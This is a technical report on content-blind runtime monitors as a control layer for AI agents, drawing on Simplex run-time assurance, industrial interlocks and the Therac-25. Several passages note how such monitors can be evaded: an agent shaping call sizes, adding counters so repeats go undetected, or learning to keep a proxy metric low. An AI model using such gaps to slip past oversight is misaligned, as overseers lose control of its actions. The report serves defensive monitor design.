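# Content-blind runtime monitors as a safety layer for autonomous AI agents

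## What a content-blind monitor is and what it can see

A content-blind runtime monitor is a program that watches an AI agent as it runs and can stop it, using only metadata. It receives the number of actions the agent has taken, their size, cost and timing, and which agent took each one. It never receives the text that the agent reads or writes. Similarly, a household fuse melts when too much current flows, regardless of what the current is for. The usual alternative is a content-reading monitor, most often a second language model that reads and judges the agent's prompts, actions or outputs.

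The idea comes from safety-critical engineering, where designers pair a complex controller with a simple, trusted fallback that takes over when the monitor intervenes. Applying it to AI agents depends on how they run, because that determines what the monitor can count.

### How an agent runs

An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model generates text, and ordinary software around it, called the host runtime (developers often call it the harness), does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop for OpenAI's coding agent. The host runtime assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model responds in tokens, the short fragments of text that models process and providers charge for. The response is either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request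 for the host runtime to do something, such as run a command or query a database. The host runtime carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends it to the model again. The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools.

The model only produces text. The host runtime acts on that text, for example by changing files or moving money, and it can log a line for each action. One line may cover a lot of activity. If the agent calls a script that sends ten thousand network requests, the host runtime logs one call.

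Each query also contains the whole conversation so far, so the input grows during a run. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, enough to exhaust the context window, the most text a model can handle in one query. Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a set threshold. Someone watching only the numbers would therefore see the input climb query by query, drop sharply and climb again in a healthy run. A rule that treated growing input as a sign of trouble would stop nearly every long job.

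An agent's tools may include one that starts another agent. The parent hands over part of its task, and the subagent runs its own loop with its own history and returns a result. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes supervisor–worker teams of this kind, in which a coordinator splits up the task, assigns the pieces and settles disagreements. Subagents that have the same tool can start their own subagents, so the agents form a tree. The host runtime starts each agent, so it can record which agent requested it.

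### The event record

The metadata about one action is its event record. An invented example, for a subagent that has just run a command:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time | 14:02:31 |
| Agent | a-17 |
| Parent agent | a-03 |
| Tool | shell |
| Size of input | 212 bytes |
| Cost of the model query that requested the call | $0.031 |
| Duration | 1,840 ms |
| Size of result | 48,310 bytes |
| Exit status | 0 (success) |

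The host runtime left out the command itself, the names of the files it touched, the 48 kilobytes it printed, the user's original request, and any reason the model gave for making the call, although it had access to all of these. The command may have searched a folder of source code or printed a list of customers, either of which fits in 212 bytes.

The information in the last three rows exists only after the call has finished. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) distinguishes events that report an operation from events that hold it back until a monitor has answered, and only the latter allow prevention. A monitor therefore cannot refuse a call because its result is enormous, but it can refuse the next call.

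Similar records are already in common use. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, records the tool's name, whether the call succeeded, how long it took, and the sizes of the input and result in bytes for each completed tool call. Separate events record the tokens and estimated cost of each model query, and traces place a subagent's activity under the call that started it. By default, the records include the prompt's length but omit its text and any tool arguments. Events from Cowork, another Anthropic product, also "include metadata only" unless an administrator chooses otherwise.

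OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, makes the same division. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommend recording a tool's name but make its arguments and results opt-in, warning that they may contain sensitive information. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provide standard fields for the agent's identity, the conversation, the model and the token counts, and also make messages and instructions opt-in. An operator can therefore get most of the input for a content-blind monitor from existing tools, but not the means to stop an agent. Claude Code exports only the raw stream of events, and Anthropic leaves detecting anomalies to whoever receives it.

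A monitor can use simple arithmetic to derive more informative quantities from a stream of records. *LumiMAS* (2025), a framework for monitoring groups of agents, counts model queries, tool failures, and consecutive repeated actions. It also computes the average and largest token count per query and the variance of output length, among other measures.

### Grades of blindness

Blindness comes in degrees. Ferrando's design gives every monitor its own projection, a filter that selects or redacts fields before the monitor receives them, so that two monitors can watch the same agent with different views. Four such views cover most of the range:

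| What the monitor receives | A rule it can apply | What it learns about content |
|---|---|---|
| Totals of calls, tokens, money and time | Stop the run at $40 | Nothing beyond volume |
| Tool names as well | Allow 20 calls an hour to the email tool | The kind of action |
| Hashes of arguments as well | Stop after 15 identical calls in a row | Whether two calls are the same |
| Full arguments and results | Refuse email to addresses outside the company | Everything |

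In the rest of this report, a "content-blind" monitor is one that works from totals, tool names and hashes and does not receive arguments or results. Tool names and hashes are borderline cases, for different reasons.

A tool's name gives the monitor some information about what the agent is doing, because "send email" and "read file" describe different acts. The amount of information depends on how narrowly the developers have defined each tool. A "shell" tool, for example, can do anything from listing a folder to erasing a disk. A company that connects its own tools may also give them names that leak the identity of a client or project. Claude Code by default replaces the name of any tool from a user-configured server with "mcp_tool". The safest arrangement is for the host runtime to translate each tool into a number from a fixed list, so the monitor can distinguish between tools without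 seeing their names.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and different texts almost always give different ones, so a monitor can detect that an agent has made the same call forty times without learning what the call was. However, anyone who can guess a short text can confirm the guess by hashing it and comparing the results. Anthropic makes its hash of an organisation's managed settings opt-in for this reason, since a short policy "can be recovered by hashing guesses". A keyed hash prevents this by mixing in a secret that only the host runtime holds. Comparing hashes also misses near-repeats, because changing one character yields an unrelated hash. An agent that puts a fresh counter in every request therefore appears never to repeat itself.

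Very short hashes cause the opposite error, making different calls look identical. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) reduces each call's arguments to one of 10,000 values, so a run of about 120 different calls has an even chance of containing at least one false match. This hardly affects a rule that looks for fifteen identical calls in a row, but it would seriously affect one that triggers on the first repeat.

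A number is content-blind only if it can be obtained without reading the content, so a file's length qualifies but a count of particular words in it does not. One feature in *LumiMAS*, for example, is a count of how often the word "Error" appears in the model's output, which requires reading that output. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes a rule-based monitor for data pipelines that makes no model calls and returns one of five verdicts, from "continue" to "abort". Its thresholds include cost, which is metadata, but also the share of empty values in a table, which requires looking inside the table.

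### Reasons for leaving the content out

The first advantage of such a monitor is that it can be small enough to check. A spending limit needs only a running sum and a comparison, so a programmer can read all the code in minutes and test its edge cases. Nobody can inspect a large language model that thoroughly. But the monitor also depends on accurate records, and the software that produces them is neither small nor simple. Anthropic documents one such fault in Claude Code. Before version 2.1.214, when a response reported its usage in several parts, Claude Code inflated its cost and token counts by roughly one full request for each part after the first. A correctly written spending limit that used those figures would have tripped early.

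*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tests a monitor that makes no model calls and finds that it takes a median of 7 microseconds per run, compared with 3.6 seconds of model time, or about 1/500,000 as long. This monitor is not fully content-blind, because it also searches the text for expressions of uncertainty and unsupported numbers. A monitor that only keeps counts should take no longer.

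A language-model monitor costs money for every token it reads or writes. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), this cost grows with the square of the number of messages if the monitor re-reads the entire history at each step. In a run of 200 messages of 500 tokens each, a monitor that reads each message once processes 100,000 tokens, while one that re-reads everything after each message processes 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 200), or about 10 million. Caching repeated text makes re-reading cheaper. Some monitors read only the newest message, but they may miss a harm that someone has spread over several. Even with these savings, the cost of reading gives operators a reason to check only some of what an agent does, whereas counting is cheap enough to do on every action.

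Counting also produces the same verdict every time for the same sequence of records, so an operator can replay a false trip (an intervention that stopped legitimate work) and find which threshold caused it. A language model's scores can vary between samples, and the benchmark averages five samples per score for the prompted monitors it runs locally.

Agents read web pages, emails and documents from strangers, and some of that text contains instructions aimed at the model, an attack known as prompt injection. Nowaczyk advises treating all untrusted text as data and never as instructions, which he admits is "easier said than done". A content-reading monitor built on a language model faces the same difficulty because it reads much of the same text. A monitor that only keeps a running total can't be persuaded by text. Persuasion is the only thing this protects it from, because the agent still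 chooses how large, frequent and expensive its calls are, and so has some control over the numbers.

Finally, an operator needs no permission to store text that the monitor never receives. OpenTelemetry leaves out prompts and outputs by default because of storage costs, regulation, and the need to give different staff access to operational data and to users' data. Metadata can also be private. Claude Code's records can include the user's email address, and a log of who worked when, on which tools and for how long reveals a lot about a person. The exposure is still smaller than with text, and an operator can reduce it further by replacing names with arbitrary identifiers.

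### The price

A content-blind monitor cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one when it records the same measurements for both. For example, an agent that emails the quarterly accounts to the finance director uses the same tool, sends the same number of bytes and spends the same amount as one that emails them to a competitor.

Ferrando gives the limit an exact form. Write obs(τ) for a monitor's view of a run τ, and b(τ) for the correct answer about that run, say "allow" or "stop". A monitor that uses only this view can answer correctly on every possible run if and only if, for any two runs τ and τ′,

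obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′).

If two runs look identical to the monitor, any rule based only on what the monitor sees must give them the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them whenever the correct verdicts differ. A better algorithm can't fix this, because the monitor never receives the information that distinguishes the runs. It can refuse every ambiguous case, but then it stops the good run along with the bad one. If runs that look identical always share a correct verdict, the rule can return that verdict.

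The theorem concerns perfect answers, so a blind monitor might still be useful if harmful runs usually looked odd. For attacks that tamper with tool calls, the evidence is discouraging. Zavrak argues that such attacks mostly change the content of the calls and leave their structure intact, and a detector restricted to tool names, argument hashes and response lengths did far worse than one that read the text. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* reports the same problem with a check that counts errors. Because a corrupted but well-formed call executes normally, the check fired no more often on runs with such a call than on the same tasks without one.

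Another component can make part of the judgement before the monitor does its check. In one of Ferrando's examples, a monitor must confirm that somebody approved an action, and it receives a single trusted yes or no instead of the credential that establishes the approval. This makes the rule enforceable while keeping the monitor content-blind. But the other component has to read the credential, and the monitor relies on its answer even when it is wrong.

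### Three failures that show in the numbers

Blindness costs least where the harm lies in the amount of activity. Three failures of this kind matter most for agents:

- In a **runaway loop**, an agent keeps acting without getting any nearer to finishing its task.
- In a **resource grab**, an agent takes far more computing power, money, storage or access than its task needs.
- In a **delegation explosion**, agents start subagents that start further subagents, until far more are at work than the task called for.

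Ten thousand needless calls cost the same whatever they contain, so a monitor can find them by counting, but the count can't establish that they were needless. An agent that runs the same tests sixty times may be stuck or may be working through sixty separate bugs, and the token totals can be identical in both cases. Nowaczyk recommends limiting steps or time to stop unproductive loops, and capping rounds, time and cost to stop runaway dialogues between agents, but concedes that the right thresholds are not always easy to find. Setting a limit too low stops legitimate work, while setting it too high allows most of the damage to happen before the limit is reached.

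## The Simplex architecture: a complex controller with a verified fallback

The Simplex architecture is a well-known way of pairing a complex controller with a simple fallback. Lui Sha and colleagues developed it in the 1990s at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute to let engineers change the software of a running factory or radar without endangering it. Engineers have since applied the idea to aircraft, spacecraft, cars and robots, often under the broader name of run time assurance.

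### Upgrading a system that cannot stop

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had found a small change to the control software that improved yield and quality. The change had worked on a pilot plant, but the line manager refused to install it because the technician who wrote the original code had left, and the last attempt to modify it had shut down the process at a cost of thousands of dollars. *Evolving dependable real-time systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi) adds that commercial components force such changes on their users because vendors issue upgrades, some of which contain bugs.

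The standard protection at the time was to run the same program on several computers and use the output that most of them agreed on. This guards against a broken computer but not against a mistake in the program, which every copy shares. It also creates what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If engineers install a new version on a minority of the computers, the others outvote it, so it has no effect. If they install it on a majority and it contains a bug, the system fails.

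The Simplex architecture drops the requirement that redundant parts agree. Two controllers may give different outputs as long as both satisfy the same safety requirements, just as an oxygen mask works less well than a pressurised cabin but still keeps passengers alive. The requirements cover the inputs, the outputs and the state of the equipment, and deliberately leave out the controllers' internal state, so an engineer can replace a controller with one that works on entirely different principles.

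The group demonstrated this with an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps moving its base. Audience members could rewrite the control program while it ran and insert any bug. Their changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse. A version with three computers also withstood sabotage by someone with full administrative control of one of the computers. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a vapour-deposition process used in making semiconductors.

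Sha later gave a general argument for keeping the trusted part simple. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 paper of the same name, lists its three postulates: complexity breeds bugs, some bugs are much harder to remove than others, and all budgets are finite. One formula that fits them gives the probability R that a program runs for a time t without failing:

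R = e^(−kCt/E)

Here C is the program's complexity, E is the effort its developers put into it, and k is a constant. Suppose a team can write a program with kCt/E = 0.1, so that R is 90.5%. If the team splits into three groups that each write a version with a third of the effort, the reliability of each version falls to 74%, and a majority vote among them is right 83% of the time. If the team instead puts its whole effort into a program one-tenth as complex, R rises to 99%. Under the formula, voting is more reliable than a single full-effort version once that version would be more than about 96% reliable, but only if the three voting versions fail independently, which developers have no method of ensuring.

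A simpler program usually does less, so Sha proposed keeping the complex one and using the simple one to protect the critical requirements. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a University of Illinois lecture based on Sha's slides, gives the example of a student who must write a sorting routine. The student is certain to get bubble sort right, but has only a 50% chance with quick sort, which is faster. A slow program earns a B and an incorrect one fails, so the student should run quick sort, catch any failure and switch to bubble sort. In Foo's variant, bubble sort always runs on the output of quick sort, which takes very little time if the list is already in order. This works only if the faulty quick sort has not lost any entries, because bubble sort cannot restore them. Foo also cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated primary flight controller and a secondary one based on the older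 747's.

### The three parts and the switching rule

A Simplex system has an advanced controller, a fallback and a decision module. The advanced controller performs the system's main task, and nobody has proved it safe. It may be a neural network, a large optimisation program or a human being. The fallback, which engineers usually call the baseline controller, does something much simpler, such as braking to a halt, and its designers have verified it. The decision module, which is the monitor in this design, reads the state of the equipment at fixed intervals and selects which controller's commands to carry out.

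The decision module has to act before something goes wrong. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet broken the rule against collisions, but its brakes can no longer prevent one. The module therefore needs a definition of the recoverable region, which is the set of states from which the fallback could take over and keep the system safe from then on.

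Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the region exactly. Write f(s, a) for the state that follows state s after one control period of action a, and β(s) for the action that the fallback would take in s. The recoverable region R is the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and satisfies

s ∈ R implies f(s, β(s)) ∈ R.

By definition, the fallback keeps the system inside the region R once it is there. If the advanced controller proposes action a, the module allows it only if f(s, a) is in R, and otherwise carries out β(s). A system that starts in R therefore stays there, whichever controller's action is used. The proof doesn't depend on how the advanced controller works or how good it is. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety case becomes no harder as the advanced controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it after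 each update.

When the module has no access to the advanced controller's next action, it must switch to the fallback unless the fallback could still keep the system safe after one more period of the most dangerous action available.

As an example, a car is travelling towards a wall at 20 m/s. The fallback brakes at 5 m/s², the decision module checks every 0.1 seconds, and the advanced controller can accelerate at up to 3 m/s². A car moving at speed v and braking at rate b stops in a distance of v²/(2b), so the fallback needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop the car from 20 m/s.

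Switching at 40 m would still be too late. If the car is 40.1 m from the wall at one check, the module leaves the advanced controller in charge, and by the next check the car might be about 38 m away and moving faster. In one period of full acceleration, the car covers 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1², or about 2.0 m, and reaches 20.3 m/s. From that speed it needs 20.3²/(2 × 5), or about 41.2 m, to stop. The module must therefore switch when the distance to the wall falls to about 43.2 m.

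The additional 3.2 m is needed because the next command is unknown. This margin grows steeply if the checks are less frequent. With one check per second, the car could cover 21.5 m and reach 23 m/s between checks, so the switch would have to come at 74.4 m. The margin shrinks if the module receives each command before it takes effect, like a monitor that can hold back an agent's tool call. At the original check rate, the module could then allow a command to keep a steady speed for one period down to 42 m.

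### Computing the recoverable region

A formula can describe the recoverable region for a car approaching a wall. The simulated F-16 fighter in one of the studies below has 16 state variables, including position, rotation and engine lag, and nobody can write down its recoverable region by inspection. For systems like this, engineers either work out a region in advance or test whether individual states are recoverable while the system is running.

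The classical tool for working out a region in advance is a Lyapunov function. This is a quantity, similar to energy, that is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing while the fallback is in control. If it starts below some level, it stays below it, so the system cannot leave the set of states below that level. If that set contains no unsafe state, it is a valid region for the switching rule.

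Hobbs and colleagues work through the case of a mass on a damped spring. Its position x and speed v must both stay between −1 and 1, and its acceleration under the fallback is −x − v. They use the function

V = 1.2x² + 0.2xv + 1.1v².

Differentiating V and substituting for the acceleration gives a rate of change of −0.2x² − 2v², which is negative everywhere except at the origin. The contour V = 1 is an ellipse that fits inside the square of permitted states, so the fallback can recover from any state within the ellipse. The ellipse covers about 69% of the square. The fallback can also recover from some states outside the ellipse, but a module that uses this ellipse treats them as unrecoverable and switches earlier than it needs to.

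If the equipment's behavior and limits are both linear, a standard computation finds the largest ellipsoid that fits within those limits. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, point out that no method as direct exists for nonlinear systems, which has kept the traditional design from wider use. Chemical processes often lack a precise model, and Foo notes that engineers may have to find the region by experiment.

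Alternatively, the module can look ahead during operation. Before allowing an action, it simulates what would happen if the fallback took over immediately afterwards. It checks that the system would stay within its limits for some seconds and end in a state already known to be safe, such as a parked vehicle or an aircraft flying in a circle. If wind or sensor error makes the future uncertain, the module uses reachability analysis to compute all the states the system could reach, and requires every one of them to pass. Looking ahead can certify many more states than an ellipse computed in advance, but it takes more computing power while the system runs, and the predictions become less accurate the further ahead they go.

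The fallback and the decision module must also be correct, since they protect the rest of the system. Hobbs and colleagues describe verifying the parts separately, where engineers prove what each part guarantees when its inputs meet certain assumptions, then check that the other parts satisfy those assumptions. A standard for unmanned aircraft, first published by ASTM in 2017, builds on this kind of design.

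Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) observed that even a formally verified application can fail because of faults in the operating system or the processor, and proposed a version of Simplex that uses both hardware and software to protect against those faults. The 1995 design already dealt with one such danger, a faulty controller that uses so much processor time that the safety code cannot run. Sha and colleagues suggested either giving the safety code priority or counting the processor cycles the controller uses and comparing the total with an expected value. The second option is a content-blind check in this report's sense.

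### Later variants

In the traditional design, according to Phan and colleagues, the fallback keeps control permanently once it has taken over. This is safe but may leave the task unfinished, since a car that has braked to a halt never reaches its destination. If control returns as soon as the danger has passed, the system may switch back and forth rapidly at the boundary, wearing out its machinery. Neural Simplex, their version for neural-network controllers, uses a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. The module either simulates the advanced controller for a number of steps to check that it would not trigger another switch, or waits until the state is well inside the region.

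Neural Simplex also tries to correct the controller. While the fallback is in control, the neural network continues to propose actions, which are not carried out, and a training program penalises it for any that would have left the recoverable region. Phan and colleagues compared this with the more obvious method of replacing each bad action with the fallback's action and training on the replacement. They trained controllers for an inverted pendulum both ways, using two learning algorithms, and tested each from 1,000 starting positions. The controllers trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in every test, after about 15 steps on average. Those trained with penalties completed all 500 steps every time. A controller apparently does not learn to avoid mistakes if its training never includes their consequences. Penalising trips is reasonable here because the switching condition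 follows the actual danger, so the network can avoid a trip only by staying recoverable. If a monitor measured only a rough proxy for danger, a controller could also avoid trips by learning to keep the proxy low.

Switching to full braking is abrupt. Hobbs and colleagues describe a gentler method, active set invariance filtering, which replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. A car approaching a wall would gradually lose the ability to accelerate, well before it needed to brake hard. The method suits commands that vary continuously, such as thrust or steering angle.

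Black-Box Simplex, by Mehmood and colleagues, removes the need to verify the fallback. At each step, the advanced controller proposes one command, and an unverified baseline controller adds a sequence of commands meant to bring the system to a state where it will stay safe. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. If the sequence is safe, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If the sequence is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module discards it and continues with the last sequence that passed. As long as the system starts with a checked sequence, it always has one to fall back on.

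Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers do, as long as the module accepts only safe sequences. A module that rejected every proposal would also meet this condition but wouldn't be useful, so they prove a second theorem. It shows that the advanced controller keeps control throughout if it proposes only recoverable commands and the other two parts find and accept a safe sequence whenever one exists.

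They tested the design in two simulations. In the first, 12 robots spaced around a circle had to reach the opposite side. The module rejected the proposed commands ten times, and all the robots arrived. The closest any two came was 1.724 units, above the minimum of 1.7. With uncertainty added to the positions and speeds of seven robots, the safety check took about two milliseconds on a laptop.

In the second simulation, groups of F-16s flew towards the centre of a circle. The baseline controller used neural networks that other researchers had compressed from a collision avoidance system designed for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, while Black-Box Simplex kept them 1,602 feet apart, just over the required 1,500. With four, both controllers were safe, but the networks alone forced wide detours that kept the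 aircraft 5,342 feet apart, whereas Black-Box Simplex let them pass at 1,600 feet and stay closer to their intended routes. With fifteen, the networks alone led to a collision, while Black-Box Simplex maintained 1,500.5 feet.

These margins are thin because the module intervenes only when its model predicts a violation. Real aircraft would not match the model's predictions exactly, as the simulated ones did, so an operator would need a larger buffer or the slower calculation that allows for uncertainty. Without a verified fallback, the model and the software that runs the check must be shown to be correct instead.

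### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in fighter aircraft since 2014. It is meant to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The pilot takes the place of the advanced controller. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When the path, with a buffer added, touches the ground, the system rolls the aircraft level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the terrain.

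Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona in May 2016. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

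The Air Force's Air Combat Command reports that tests of the system ending in 2010 covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. Installation on the F-16 began in September 2014, and the system saved two pilots within four months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. By 2016 more than 600 F-16s carried it, and the student's rescue was its fourth. Asia Times later reported an Air Force Safety Center spokesman's count of ten lives and nine aircraft saved. The F-35 received the system in 2019, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes technicians still maintaining it on F-16s in March 2026. The service figures count successes, so they don't give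 the share of crashes that the system failed to prevent.

The designers worried at least as much about false trips. Hobbs and colleagues list the main requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. This order, which puts the system's purpose last, proved critical to its acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off and lose all its protection. The requirements therefore allow the pilot to interrupt a recovery, choose a smaller safety buffer for low flying, or turn off the system. The system also stays inactive during landings.

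To find out what pilots would regard as interference, researchers in a 1995 study had them fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They measured how much time remained before even an immediate recovery would scrape the ground, and from the results set a limit of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that begins with less time remaining does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted. The designers therefore had to fit their allowances for sensor error, map error and delay within 1.5 seconds. A larger margin seems to have no drawback in the braking example, but here it would have annoyed the pilots, who could respond by disabling the system.

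The right balance differs between applications. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, where failing to detect a person is much worse than reopening unnecessarily, since passengers can usually take the stairs. They also advise against adding such a system if a simple controller could do the whole job, because the additional parts can fail or be attacked.

### Three conditions for the guarantee

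The Simplex guarantee covers any advanced controller, however bad, but it depends on three conditions about everything else.

The system must be able to measure the state that matters. Sha and colleagues assume it can, and Phan and colleagues warn that reconstructing a partly hidden state from past observations is prone to error. A wrong measurement can make the fallback dangerous. If the navigation unit failed, for example, Auto GCAS might roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so Auto GCAS does not activate when it detects a failure in a part it depends on.

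The designers must also know a recoverable region or have a reliable way to test whether a state is in one. This requires a model of how the system behaves, including the worst that the advanced controller and the surroundings can do in one period. If the car in the example could accelerate at 6 m/s² instead of 3, switching at 43.2 m would be too late.

Finally, the fallback must be safe from every state in that region, for as long as it is in control. A car's fallback can be to stop, but an aeroplane may have to circle until someone intervenes. Safety also depends on the circumstances. Pulling up sharply is safe in open sky but not while connected to a tanker, and Auto GCAS does not activate during aerial refuelling. The fallback may also have to work within a time limit. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, criticise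 existing methods for designing fallbacks because those methods set no deadline for correcting a dangerous course.

None of these conditions concerns the controller's reasoning. When the student pilot blacked out, Auto GCAS could not distinguish unconsciousness from distraction or a deliberate dive, and did not need to. It had the aircraft's position, speed and attitude, and a map of the ground. A content-blind monitor for an AI agent also has no information about the agent's reasons, but it usually has much less information about the agent's environment. It may have an exact total of the money spent but no information about which files the agent has deleted, so whether a software agent meets the three conditions depends on the harm in question.

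## Hard interlocks and where a monitor must sit

The Simplex architecture needs a fallback that can take over the equipment. An interlock is a simpler, fixed protection that can only block or stop something. It makes a dangerous action impossible unless some condition holds, whatever the controller commands. In a microwave oven, for example, a door switch cuts the power whenever the door is open, regardless of the cooking programme. A spending limit can act as an interlock on an AI agent, but only if the agent has no other way to spend.

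### Protection systems in industrial plants

In a chemical plant, a control system keeps the pressure in a vessel near its target by adjusting the flow into it. Engineers add a separate protection system in case the control system fails. It has its own pressure sensor, a simple logic unit that compares the reading with a fixed limit, and its own shut-off valve. If the two systems shared a sensor and it stuck at a normal reading, the controller could overfill the vessel without triggering a shutdown. If they shared a valve and it jammed open, neither system could use it to stop the flow.

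Engineers usually design the protection system so that its own breakdown stops the process. Compressed air holds the shut-off valve open against a spring, so the valve closes if the air, the power or the signal fails. In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, and cutting the current drops them in. Such reactors often have four channels measuring each important quantity, and the rods drop when any two channels send a shutdown signal. A single faulty channel therefore can't cause a false shutdown or prevent a necessary one.

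A monitor for an agent can follow the same principle. If each action needs the monitor's permission, the agent stops when the monitor crashes. If the agent continues until the monitor sends a stop signal, a crash removes the limit, possibly without anyone noticing.

### Probability of failure on demand

A protection system is idle most of the time, so a fault can stay hidden until the system is needed. Engineers therefore estimate its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it will not act when a dangerous condition arises. If hidden faults occur in a device at a constant rate λ, and technicians test and repair it at intervals of length T, a fault stays hidden for half an interval on average, so the probability is about λT/2. For a valve that develops a hidden fault once in 50 years, yearly tests give a probability of 0.02 × 1/2, or one in 100. Monthly tests would reduce it to about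 one in 1,200.

IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, sorts these probabilities into four safety integrity levels. For systems that have to act no more than once a year, the bands are:

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
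| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

For systems that act more often, the standard uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead.

A safety integrity level applies to the whole chain of sensor, logic and actuator. If the sensor fails on 0.3% of demands, the logic on 0.01% and the actuator on 1%, the chain fails on about 1.3%, and perfect logic would hardly improve it. The logic of a content-blind monitor is easy to make reliable, so the weak points are much more likely to be the records that feed the monitor and the mechanism that stops the agent.

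These probabilities describe hardware that fails at random. A software bug produces the same failure whenever the same conditions recur, so IEC 61508 sets requirements for how developers specify, write and test software, and makes them stricter at higher levels. For the same reason, a software limit's past success is a poor guide to its reliability. A spending limit may stop a thousand runaway loops and still fail every time an agent spends through an account that the limit does not cover.

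### Shared failures

A second protection system can back up an unreliable one. Suppose the two are identical, each fails on one demand in 100, and either can stop the process alone. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.01 × 0.01 of demands, or one in 10,000.

Now suppose that 10% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Writing p for one channel's probability of failure and β for the shared fraction, the probability that both fail is

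βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about one in 925. The shared failures account for almost all of it, so adding more identical channels barely helps:

| Identical channels | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 10% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

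Reducing the shared fraction from 10% to 2% would lower the two-channel system's failure probability to about one in 3,400, a much larger improvement than adding a third channel would bring.

A common cause can be a power supply, a flood, or a technician who miscalibrates every sensor in the same way. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) write in *GURU* that the main concern in the digital control systems of nuclear plants is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs.

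Two monitors written by different teams will still both miss any action that the host runtime fails to record if they receive the same event records. An operator learns more by comparing figures from separate sources, such as the host runtime's token count and the provider's bill.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and government records.

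The earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the electron beam. In the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software for these functions and chose not to duplicate all the hardware safeguards. AECL's 1983 safety analysis assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and left out any that remained. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion and gave no justification.

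One programmer wrote the Therac-25's software. Several of its tasks shared memory without proper coordination, so an operator who edited a prescription at the wrong moment could trigger an error. The older Therac-20 contained the same programming error implicated in the deaths at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, but Leveson and Turner report that its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. Nobody recognised the problem on the Therac-20 until after the Therac-25 accidents, because it had injured no one.

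The Therac-25's concentrated beam also overloaded the chambers that measured the dose, so they indicated a low one. In February 1986, AECL told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible. The first of the two Tyler overdoses happened the next month.

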